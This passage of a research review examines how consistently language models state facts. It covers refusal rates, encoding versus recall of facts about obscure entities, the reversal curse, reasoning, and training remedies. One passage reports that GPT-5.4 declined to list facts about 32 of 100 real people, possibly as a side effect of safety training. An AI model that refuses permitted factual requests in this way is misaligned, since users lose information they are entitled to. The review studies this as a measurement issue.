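GPT-4's results in *Head-to-Tail* can illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose its answers match in 80% of pairs for facts it got right, 40% for facts it got wrong and 100% for facts it was unsure about. These percentages are invented, but the shares of right, wrong and unsure answers come from *Head-to-Tail*.

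| Scoring | Most popular | Least popular |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" counts as a matching answer | 78% | 87% |
| Questions answered "unsure" left out | 65% | 62% |

GPT-4 would seem more consistent about obscure entities if the score included refusals, and slightly less consistent if it excluded them. The second row is also biased, because it leaves out the questions on which the model was least certain, and more of those are about obscure entities. A fair report should give the refusal rate for each group and count a switch between an answer and a refusal as a change.

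Sun and colleagues found that allowing refusals made ChatGPT's answers more stable. When they asked it the same 1,200 questions again, 18% of its answers changed. Asking for brief answers reduced this to 4%, and also allowing "unsure" and giving two worked examples, one with the answer "unsure", reduced it to 1%. They didn't reword the questions or report these rates by popularity. But if a model says "unsure" mostly about obscure entities, as GPT-4 did, allowing that answer should stabilise its answers about them the most.

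How often a model declines to answer also depends on the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B four worked examples, all with real answers, and it declined only 13% of the unanswerable questions. When two of the four examples had "unsure" as the answer, it declined 95% of them. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60% to 46%, so the new examples also made it decline some questions it could have answered. The same model could look consistent or inconsistent about obscure entities, depending on the examples in its prompt.

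Recent models differ widely in how often they do this. *Beyond Questions* also asked for facts about 100 entities that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", with instructions to return an empty list for unknown subjects. GPT-5.4 still gave facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

GPT-5.4 also declined to list facts about many real people, returning an empty list for 32 of 100, compared with at most 16 of 100 entities of any other type. *Beyond Questions* suggests this may be a side effect of safety training. If so, a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the facts, and a comparison of popular and obscure entities should include the same proportion of people in each group.

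The amount of reasoning before an answer can change how often a model declines. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest. Recall rose from 17% to 31%, while precision fell from 85% to 77%. The model had the same stored information at both settings, so it could produce many of the facts missing from its shorter lists.

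## Whether facts about obscure entities are missing or hard to recall

A language model that wrongly answers a question about an obscure entity may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it. A model that never learned the fact should get every wording of the question wrong, apart from lucky guesses, whereas a model that has trouble recalling it may answer correctly for some wordings and not others.

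Two groups of researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions in 2026. One found that the strongest models had learned nearly all the facts they were asked about, including obscure ones, but often failed to recall them. The other found that smaller models couldn't answer most questions about obscure entities, and argued that these models lacked the facts. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups tested different models and facts. But the first group's definitions also make the recall problem look larger than it is, and the second group's test doesn't distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it can't recall.

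### Testing a fact with and without its context

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. They count a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when given the preceding article text. The model recalls an encoded fact if it can produce it in answer to a question without that text.

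Two tasks test encoding. In one, the model sees the article up to just before Paterson's name and must continue it. In the other, a question asking for the bassist's name replaces the unfinished sentence. Four other questions leave out the article. Two direct questions name the band and ask for Paterson, and two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to the article's wording, and the other is phrased as a person might ask it.

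The model answers each question eight times and passes it if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding task, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking (reasoning in writing before the answer), but always measured encoding without it.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
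|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Calderon and colleagues compared obscure facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma 3 models. They concluded that the strongest models have mostly learned obscure facts and that the main difficulty is recalling them.

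A model might sometimes pass an encoding task by guessing the answer from the context, which is typically about 100 words from the article. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess this way. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of facts, so guessing can't be easy, though a stronger model would guess better.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Passing at least one of the two encoding tasks is much easier than passing all four questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of these six tests, independently. It will pass at least one encoding task for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and all four questions for 66% (0.9⁴). By WikiProfile's definitions, it would seem to have encoded almost every fact but be unable to recall a third of them, even though seeing the article made no difference to its chance of passing.

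The same rules affect the comparison of popular and obscure facts. The table below gives the pass rates for a single task or question that would have produced Gemini-3-Pro's results, again assuming independence.

| | Popular | Obscure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, as published | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Implied pass rate for one encoding task | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
| Known if encoded, as published | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
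| Implied pass rate for one question | 96% | 89% | 7 points |

Under these assumptions, popularity would matter more for encoding than for recall, the opposite of the published pattern. The assumptions are extreme, because a model that passes with one wording will usually pass with a similar one. If the results were perfectly correlated, the published gaps would also be the gaps for single questions. The actual single-question gaps must lie between these two extremes, and pass rates for each task by popularity would show where.

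GPT-5's results suggest that success on the direct and reverse questions, at least, is close to independent. Of the facts it had encoded, it answered both wordings of the direct question correctly for 82.9% and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%. If the two directions were independent, it would have answered all four questions correctly for 61%, and it did so for about 65%. These figures imply that it missed at least one wording in each direction for only about 8% of the encoded facts, so most of its recall failures were in one direction only.

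### The reversal curse

Reverse questions caused more of these failures than direct ones, and recall was lower for them in 12 of the 13 models. Researchers call this difficulty the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, give the example of a model that learns that Alice's husband is Bob but can't work out that Bob's wife is Alice. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model only on statements in the first order, it almost never succeeded in the reverse order.

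Calderon and colleagues see this as a failure of recall. When they made their questions multiple-choice with four options, the reverse versions were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. They argue that a model that had linked the two entities in only one direction should struggle with reverse questions in any format.

That argument has a gap, because a correct multiple-choice answer doesn't show that the model learned the fact in both directions. The question names Paterson and offers Love and Money as one of four bands. A model that can only recall the bassist when given the band could still answer correctly by checking which band's bassist is Paterson.

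Studies that control the training text suggest that models store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained with methods that reduce the reversal curse. The models answered reverse questions correctly only if training had explicitly made them predict the entity being asked for. Even then, their internal vectors looked more like two separate entries than one fact that works in both directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the curse to the order of words in training and rules out a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training text contained both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

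If so, some of WikiProfile's recall failures are really encoding failures. The answer to both encoding tasks is the same entity as in the direct questions, so they don't show that the model has encoded the fact in reverse. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and report that reverse questions were still harder when they analyzed all the facts, encoded or not. This confirms that the difference between the directions is real, but it doesn't show that recall causes it.

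Reverse questions may also have widened the popularity gap. Their answer is often the subject of the article, so for a little-read article the model has to produce an obscure name that a direct question about the same fact would include. Calderon and colleagues checked that the difference between directions held within each type of answer, such as people or places, but reported the popularity gap only for all four questions together.

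### No overall effect of rewording

Calderon and colleagues also used WikiProfile to compare questions worded closely to the article with more naturally worded ones. They tested direct questions, reverse questions and the multiple-choice versions of each, in 13 models with and without thinking. None of the 104 tests showed a significant difference between the two wordings after they corrected for the number of tests.

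This means that neither style of wording was clearly easier overall, but individual answers could still have changed. Suppose a model passes on 70 of 100 facts with each wording. It could pass on the same 70 facts both times, or the two sets could have only 40 facts in common. In the second case, rewording changed the result for 60 of the 100 facts, although the distribution of scores is the same. Such changes would lower the share of facts counted as known, since the model has to pass with both wordings. Some of what WikiProfile counts as recall failure may therefore be ordinary inconsistency between paraphrases.

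The tests could also have missed a modest overall effect because the correction was strict. A difference would count as significant on its own only if one that large would occur by chance less than about once in 10,000 times. With 2,150 facts and a pass rate near 70%, a standard comparison of two percentages would need a gap of about 5 points to meet that threshold.

### An Arabic and English fact bank

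*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) used 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. A language model wrote an Arabic question and an English question for each fact, without translating one from the other. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then answered each question eight times without seeing the Wikipedia article. The question had the same wording each time.

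A fact is known if at least 75% of the answers are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. A fact with one correct answer out of eight valid ones therefore still counts as unknown.

The share of facts that were unknown ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among the tenth of facts with the most popular subjects, at least 58% were unknown to every model. These figures are somewhat too high because the grading software, which looked for accepted names, sometimes rejected correct answers. Checks by other language models, which covered four of the models, put the software's error rate at 5% to 13%, and most of the errors were of this kind.

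The unknown facts were largely the same in every model. For each pair of models, Aijaz and colleagues divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. This overlap was 75% to 91% for models from different families. For known facts, it was 16% to 61%.

Much of the overlap in unknown facts comes from how many of them there are. Two models that each failed on a random 90% of the facts would both fail on 81% of them, and at least one would fail on 99%, so the overlap would be 82% (81/99). In Arabic, the actual overlaps of unknown facts were 7 to 29 points above chance. The overlaps of known facts were 5 to 12 times the chance level, so the excess over chance was proportionally greater for known facts.

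### Whether the unknown facts are missing

Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models lack these facts. If the facts were absent from the web text that all developers use, the models would be expected to share the same unknowns. But developers commonly include Wikipedia in their training text, so the models had probably seen many of the articles. A fact that appears only once or twice, in one wording, could be stored in every model and still be hard to recall.

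They also point out that for 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight answers was correct. This is good evidence that the model rarely produces the fact in response to that question. It is little evidence of how the model would answer other questions about the fact, because a model that needs more context will fail however often it is asked the same question.

A third piece of evidence comes from three of the models. A simple classifier that saw only a model's internal vector from before the model began to answer scored a random known fact above a random unknown one 89% to 95% of the time. The vector therefore indicates whether the model is about to answer correctly. However, the classifier might not distinguish a fact that is stored but can't be recalled from one that was never stored.

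The results in two languages suggest that some of the unknown facts are stored. For gpt-oss-120B, 75.2% of facts were unknown in Arabic and 67.2% in English. So at least 8% of all the facts must have been unknown in Arabic but known or weak in English, which is about a tenth of the facts unknown in Arabic. Grading errors may account for part of this difference. Aijaz and colleagues leave open whether the unknown facts are missing or impossible to extract, and say that the effect is the same in practice.

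They also checked how stable their labels were by collecting eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for each of 5,004 facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of unknown facts, 93.3% of known ones and 59.6% of weak ones. The weak label is less stable partly because many weak facts lie close to a threshold. For example, a fact that a model gets right a quarter of the time will be labelled unknown in 37% of tests with eight answers.

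This retest repeated the same questions, so it measures the randomness of a model's answers and not the effect of rewording. The 98.9% figure therefore does not show whether a different wording would have turned unknown facts into known ones. For weak facts, a change of answer between two paraphrases could easily come from this randomness alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

Model size is one reason. Among the smaller models tested on WikiProfile, Gemma 3 27B had also failed to encode 24% of the facts, Gemma 3 12B 36% and Gemma 3 1B 86%. The high encoding rates come from much stronger models, none of which Aijaz and colleagues tested. Size made a similar difference in Pan and colleagues' test of disputed facts, where open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented answers 5.5% of the time on average, compared with about half the time for the strongest models.

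The facts also differ greatly in difficulty. Gemma-4-12B is newer than Gemma 3 12B and about the same size, yet it got credit for only 6.5% of the fact bank in Arabic and 10% in English. Gemma 3 12B got credit for 23.8% of WikiProfile's facts, even though each fact required passing four questions. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding in small models too. Their "obscure" facts are the least-read fifth of that selection, and many are probably better known than a typical fact in the Arabic bank.

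The language of the question seems to matter less. Asking in English instead of Arabic reduced the unknown share by 8 points for gpt-oss-120B and 3 points for Gemma-4-31B. The language of the training text could have a larger effect, since some of these facts may appear almost entirely in Arabic.

Other research shows how strongly recall depends on both size and subject. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list academic publications on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted the formula

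quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constants α, β and γ come from the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. A small model asked about a rare topic is near the bottom of the curve and a large model asked about a common one is near the top, so two tests at opposite ends could give very different impressions of the same process.

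Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar effect of model size with questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Li uses accuracy to measure how many facts a model stores. But accuracy also depends on recall and on how readily a model declines to answer, so this relationship can't show that size affects only storage.

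Smith and colleagues' explanation for their curve makes the distinction between missing and inaccessible facts less sharp. They suggest that a model stores facts in overlapping patterns that interfere with one another, and that it recalls a fact only if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. In this account, repetition in training strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less interference. A rare fact's signal could then be too weak for the model to answer a bare question, but strong enough when an article supplies more clues. Their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

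Part of the difference between the two studies comes from their definitions. WikiProfile, unlike the fact bank, has a separate test for whether a model has encoded a fact. Without that test, Gemma 3 12B's results would show only that it didn't know 76% of WikiProfile's facts, not that it had encoded many of them. Aijaz and colleagues stored a sentence of evidence from the source article for every fact, so the same kind of test should be possible on their unknown facts.

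### What thinking recovers

If thinking lets a model produce a fact that it otherwise can't, the fact was probably hard to recall rather than missing. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking let models trained to think produce 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't otherwise produce, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded.

The definitions may also explain part of this difference. An encoded fact can count as unknown because the model narrowly failed one of four questions, so a small improvement is enough to make it known. When a fact was not encoded, the model has usually failed more of the questions, and a larger improvement is needed.

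Thinking helped most where recall had been weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for obscure pages and 11 points for popular ones, which reduced the popularity gap from 21 points to 12.5. In GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones, which left a gap of 2 points between the two types.

With thinking, most of these models also answered more questions correctly nearly every time. This suggests that they were not just trying a wider range of answers and sometimes hitting the right one. Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma 3 models, which have no special training in thinking, to reason step by step. Three of the four then gave at least one correct answer to more questions, but consistently correct answers to fewer.

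In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps models answer questions that need no chain of deductions. They used a checked version of SimpleQA, along with template questions from EntityQuestions about four relations whose answers are hard to guess, such as a book's author. Each model answered every question 100 times with thinking and 100 times without. Even over 100 attempts, the models found correct answers to more questions with thinking, in some cases nearly twice as many.

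This weakens the argument that a fact must be missing if eight attempts fail. With 100 attempts, some correct answers will be guesses, but both conditions had the same number of attempts.

Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. The table shows the model's accuracy on a single attempt. The last row leaves out 25 of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 39 of the 1,000 EntityQuestions questions.

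| Before the answer | SimpleQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Full thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Repeating "Let me think" helped more than saying it once, so the model seems to use the extra text to do more computation before it answers. But longer filler stopped helping after a certain point, and over many attempts it never matched real thinking.

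The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name with thinking turned off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The model still did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length. The related facts may have some of the same effect as the article in WikiProfile's encoding tasks, by giving the model a context closer to the one in which it learned the fact.

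The related facts in a model's reasoning can also be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Models also may not reason in the most useful way by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recall facts better when the prompt explicitly tells them to think step by step.

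Thinking recovered much less from the Arabic and English fact bank, raising the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. More than three-quarters of the facts remained unknown in both languages. Aijaz and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort for gpt-oss-120B on about 150,000 facts.

| Reasoning effort | Average length in tokens | Known in Arabic | Known in English |
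|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

The results for high effort leave out about 16% of the questions, mostly because the model ran out of space before it answered.

Aijaz and colleagues also report that at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts led to a wrong answer. This is largely because they labeled facts as unknown after the models had finished thinking, which excluded any fact that thinking had recovered. The increases in known facts are better evidence, and they are small in absolute terms.

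Thinking may have produced only small gains because these models had encoded few of the facts, leaving little to recover. Li's results fit this explanation. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and did not help with the most obscure ones.

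## How training text shapes consistency and what attempted remedies show

Experiments that control a model's training text show that repetition and variety have different effects. A model can memorise a fact almost perfectly from one repeated sentence and still fail to give it when the wording changes. Varying the wording in the training text helps a lot, even when the varied sentences are about other entities. Correlations with popularity can't separate the two effects, because people write about famous entities both more often and in more ways.

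Researchers have also tried to make existing models more consistent by training them further. Most of these remedies help somewhat, but one version made BERT much more consistent and much less accurate. There is almost no evidence on whether they help with rare entities or aliases.

### Repetition without variety

To isolate the effect of repetition, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained a very small BERT from scratch on 800,000 invented facts. They wrote each fact as a bare triple of artificial names and repeated it between 1 and 100 times in exactly the same form, so frequent facts had no other advantage. The model recalled almost none of the facts that appeared fewer than 15 times and about 80% of those that appeared 100 times. These thresholds don't apply to real models, because the researchers deliberately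 made this one too small to learn every fact.

Models can learn a fact with much less repetition when it fits a pattern. In another experiment, groups of entities shared most of their attributes, as primates share many foods. The model learned the shared attributes perfectly even though each fact appeared only once, but it learned only about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, it learned all of them, but its accuracy on the shared attributes fell to about 90%. A model may therefore answer correctly about an obscure entity because the entity resembles better-known ones, and make mistakes where the entity differs from them.

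### Facts memorised in one wording

Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases: On Entity Representations, Storage Capacity, and Paraphrased Queries*, tested how well a memorised fact transfers to new wordings. They trained RoBERTa-base, already pretrained on ordinary text, on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O". They added 100,000 statements about where the same people died, so that the model could not succeed by linking each name to a single place. The model learned 98% of the statements. They then asked it for the birthplaces in other wordings.

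| Wording | Correct birthplaces |
|---|---|
| "S was born in O" (memorised) | 98% |
| The same with an ellipsis added | 95% |
| The same with an exclamation mark added | 90% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| A question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Other wordings, such as those with brackets or a misleading mention of death | 3% to 13% |

The model had memorised nearly all these facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. To measure how similarly the model represented the wordings, Heinzerling and Inui averaged its internal vectors for each template. The further a template's average was from the original's, the fewer birthplaces the model gave correctly, with a correlation of −0.68.

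Researchers trained the model on a small number of examples of each new wording. To reach 90% accuracy, the model needed 5 to 50 examples for wordings close to the original and up to 500 for the least similar. Since 500 examples cover only 0.5% of the people, they can't have taught the model everyone else's birthplace. The model must already have stored those facts and had to learn to connect the new wording with them.

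Earlier training on ordinary text helped with transfer between wordings. When Heinzerling and Inui repeated the experiment with an untrained copy of RoBERTa, transfer was much worse. For the least similar wordings, accuracy was as low as 1% to 4% even after 500 examples.

Kassner and colleagues found nearly complete transfer between two wordings when the training text showed that they were equivalent. They invented pairs of relations with the same meaning, like "can" and "is able to", and trained the model on every fact with one relation and 90% of the facts with the other. The model completed the held-out 10% correctly 98% of the time.

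A model can also learn such a rule too broadly. In a parallel experiment, Kassner and colleagues taught BERT that some relations, such as marriage, are symmetric, and it treated nearly all the others as symmetric. Even after they added evidence against this, it made the same mistake in 85% of test cases. They did not run this check for equivalent relations. A model that treated "was born in" and "lives in" as equivalent would give consistent answers that were often wrong.

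### Synthetic biographies

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li studied a more realistic case, in which a model reads short biographies and later answers questions about them. They invented 100,000 people and chose each person's details at random, so a name gave no clue to the answers. There were 67,200 possible dates of birth and generally 100 to 1,000 options for other details. They trained models on everyone's biography, then on questions about some of the people, and tested them on questions about the rest.

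In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), a model trained on one biography per person answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6%. According to Proginn's *背诵不等于理解,深度解析大模型背后的知识储存与提取*, a Chinese summary of the research, the two sets of biographies were about equally hard to memorise, and neither model size nor training time explained the difference.

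A likely reason is that a single biography always presents a fact after the same sentences. The model can learn to predict someone's employer from all of that text, but a question supplies only the name. Calderon and colleagues would call such a fact encoded but not recalled. Shuffling the sentences changes the text before each fact, so the name becomes a more useful cue. But the two results differ in both wording and sentence order, so they don't show how much each contributed.

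Varied biographies mattered less when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the training from the start. Accuracy then exceeded 85% on people whose questions the model had not seen, even with one biography per person. They compare this mixed training to studying for a test and consider it less practical. But ordinary web text contains many questions and answers, so facts that appear in only one form may be easier to extract from real models than from the model with 9.7% accuracy.

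In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li divided the people into "celebrities", who had varied biographies, and a "minority", who did not. Proginn reports that varying the celebrities' biographies greatly improved the model's answers about the minority, although varying everyone's worked best. The model therefore seems to learn from varied text a way of storing or retrieving facts that also works for other people. The minority's biographies covered the same kinds of fact as the celebrities', so the benefit might not extend to an obscure entity with unusual relations.

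*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses an adapted version of the biographies, also describes sufficient variation in the text as crucial for knowledge beyond memorisation. All these biographies are much more uniform than real text.

Training a real model on text that states a fact is also often not enough to make it give that fact reliably. Mousavi and colleagues took 41 to 60 outdated facts for each of five models and trained the models further on Wikipedia passages containing the current answers. No model scored above 25% on a measure combining success on the original questions with success on paraphrases. When the researchers instead put the right passage in the prompt, scores ranged from 17% for GPT-2 to 99% for Mistral Instruct. After the further training, the models still gave outdated answers in 42% to 69% of cases, so competition between old and new answers probably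 explains much of the failure.

### How Wikipedia mentions an entity

*LMEnt* makes it possible to study variety in natural text. It trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after labelling which entity each name, description or pronoun referred to. With these labels, researchers can find passages about the Buffalo Bills that call them only "the team".

For each fact, researchers calculated the share of relevant training text that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. Among facts mentioned in 10 to 1,000 passages, this share was slightly higher for those the model answered correctly, and the gap was larger for more frequent facts. For facts in ten passages or fewer, the share was 100% whether the model was right or wrong, so indirect mentions can't explain which of the rarest facts it learned.

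These are correlations, and the researchers propose testing them by replacing indirect mentions with names. Because they count aliases as indirect mentions, along with descriptions and pronouns, the result doesn't show whether a fact stated under a pseudonym is harder to learn. Nishida and colleagues' analysis suggested that mentions under other names helped about as much as mentions under the canonical name.

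The model forgot some facts even when the training text mentioned them often. As training went on, it learned 8% of the facts that appeared in 1 to 10 passages within a stretch of training, but forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. Some of this forgetting may be only a small change in probability between two close answers, since the test checked only whether the model's answer was right.

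When a model's answers about a fact switched more often between right and wrong during training, a false statement in the prompt could override them more easily. Li and colleagues similarly found that models more readily gave up answers that were less consistent across paraphrases. If an answer changes with the wording of the question, the model may therefore never have learned the fact securely.

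### Rewarding agreement

Elazar and colleagues tried to train BERT directly to give the same answer to paraphrases. Their method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate answers under two templates. If these are q₁ and q₂, the measure of how far they differ, called the two-sided KL divergence, is

Σ q₁ ln(q₁/q₂) + Σ q₂ ln(q₂/q₁),

where each sum covers all the candidates. Suppose one template gives NBC a probability of 60% and ABC 40%, and the other gives the reverse. Each sum is about 0.08, so the total is 0.16. Training lowers this number by bringing the two sets of probabilities together. It reaches zero when they are identical, whether the model favours NBC or ABC, so the method doesn't reward the right answer.

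To preserve the model's other abilities, they combined this consistency loss with BERT's usual task of restoring hidden words, applied to the filled-in templates. They trained the smaller version of BERT on three relations, including a series' original network, and tested it on 25 others.

| Training | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond BERT's original training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
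| Hidden words only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Both | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |

The full method raised consistency by 5.8 points on relations the model had not been trained on, which is good evidence that it learned something general about paraphrases. But training the model only to predict hidden words achieved almost half of this gain, and more than half of the gain in consistent accuracy.

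BERT was most consistent when trained with the consistency loss alone, but it was then less accurate than always giving the most common answer, which scored 24.4%. The full method avoided this drop in accuracy but did not improve results on SQuAD, a reading test, or on paraphrases of its questions.

### Removing the template's influence

If some templates favour certain answers whatever the subject, removing that bias should make a model more consistent. Yang and colleagues tested this with UniArk, which trains small added layers called adapters and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained on LAMA's single template for each relation and tested on other wordings.

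UniArk makes two changes to ordinary adapter training. The first hides the subject or the object and trains the model to assign equal probability to all the likely answers, since the template alone shouldn't favour any of them. The second gives the model each statement by itself, after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", then combines the three sets of predictions, with those from the false version counting against an answer.

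Their separate tests of the two changes show how much each contributes in BERT-large. The table includes ParaRel and the newer, more varied paraphrases that GPT-3.5 generated.

| Training | Consistency on ParaRel | Consistency on newer paraphrases | Right with subject hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters only | 65.2% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| With equal probabilities | 66.3% | 56.0% | 0.0% |
| With true and false versions | 70.5% | 60.8% | 13.2% |
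| With both (UniArk) | 71.3% | 62.9% | 0.0% |

Training for equal probabilities removed the model's ability to guess from the template but raised consistency by only 1 to 3 points. The true and false versions raised consistency by 5 to 7 points and left the guessing almost unchanged. Template bias is therefore probably not the main reason BERT's answers change, at least after adapter training.

Adapter training itself had a larger effect than either change. Without it, BERT-large's consistency on ParaRel was 46.6%. Some of the improvements may come from the models learning what kind of answer to give. On questions about official languages, for example, the adapter-trained model sometimes answered with words such as "It", and UniArk reduced these answers from 7.4% of predictions to 1.2%.

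Adding one, two or five paraphrases to UniArk's training raised consistency on ParaRel from 71.3% to at most 71.9%. Varied wording had a far larger effect in the synthetic biographies, where it was in the text from which the models first learned the facts. The comparison is indirect, because UniArk's true and false versions may already have provided some of the benefit of paraphrases.

### Linking an entity's names

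Entity-aware fine-tuning is the only one of these remedies whose developers tested it on different names for the same entity. Mousavi and colleagues gathered 9,501 documents about 28 leading athletes and trained GPT-2 XL and OLMo 1B on several versions of the documents. In one version, they replaced every variant of a name with a standard form. In another, they kept the variants but marked each one with a label unique to the athlete. They then asked the models for each athlete's team, varying both the athlete's name and the wording of the question.

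| Training text | GPT-2 XL: names / wordings | OLMo 1B: names / wordings |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28% / 24% | 13% / 44% |
| Documents without labels | 12% / 30% | 11% / 33% |
| One standard form of each name | 29% / 33% | 33% / 9% |
| A unique label for each athlete | 38% / 22% | 8% / 6% |
| Unique labels, plus type labels for other common entities | 31% / 28% | 22% / 0% |

In each cell, the first figure is agreement across names and the second is agreement across wordings. Unique labels made GPT-2 XL more consistent across names but made OLMo less consistent. Standard names made OLMo more consistent across names, but its agreement across wordings fell from 44% to 9%. The mixed effect of unique labels suggests that inconsistency across names is not just due to a missing link between an athlete's aliases, because if it were, the labels should have helped both models.

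The results are also hard to interpret because they don't include accuracy. The sample has only 28 athletes, so the 10-point gain for GPT-2 XL amounts to about three of them.

### Training on difficult paraphrases

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that lead other models to make mistakes. The small model first learned to vary the wording without changing the meaning, then received a higher reward when a paraphrase produced a wrong answer. Another language model checked that the meaning stayed the same.

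These paraphrases affected even GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. Of the PopQA questions it had answered correctly, it got 8% wrong when given one paraphrase and 18% wrong on at least one paraphrase when given five. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 37% and 82%. These rates overstate how often ordinary rewording causes errors, because the paraphrases were designed to be difficult.

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of single-fact questions. They tested it with up to eight new paraphrases of each question. The results below are for test paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3, a different model.

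| Measure | SimpleQuestions, before / after | PopQA, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every wording | 5.7% / 18.3% | 6.1% / 10.6% |
| Average accuracy | 21.6% / 26.3% | 15.9% / 17.9% |
| Right in at least one wording | 42.0% / 36.0% | 26.5% / 24.5% |

Among the SimpleQuestions facts that the model got right at least once, the share it always got right rose from 14% to 51%. On PopQA, that share rose from 23% to 43%. The number of facts it got right at least once fell, so the training mostly made its answers more reliable and added few new facts. The model may have made fewer lucky guesses, or it may have lost the ability to recall some facts.

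Yu and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the same questions without paraphrases. Ordinary training produced much of the gain in Elazar and colleagues' experiment, so some of the improvement Yu and colleagues found may also have come from practice with short factual questions.

### Rare entities, aliases and new relations

No remedy has clear results for all three of the hardest cases.

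| Remedy | Rare entities | Aliases | Relations not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss | No separate results | Not tested | Helped on 25 relations |
| UniArk | No separate results | Not tested | Not tested; only the wordings were new |
| Entity-aware fine-tuning | Not tested | Mixed results | Not tested; all questions were about teams |
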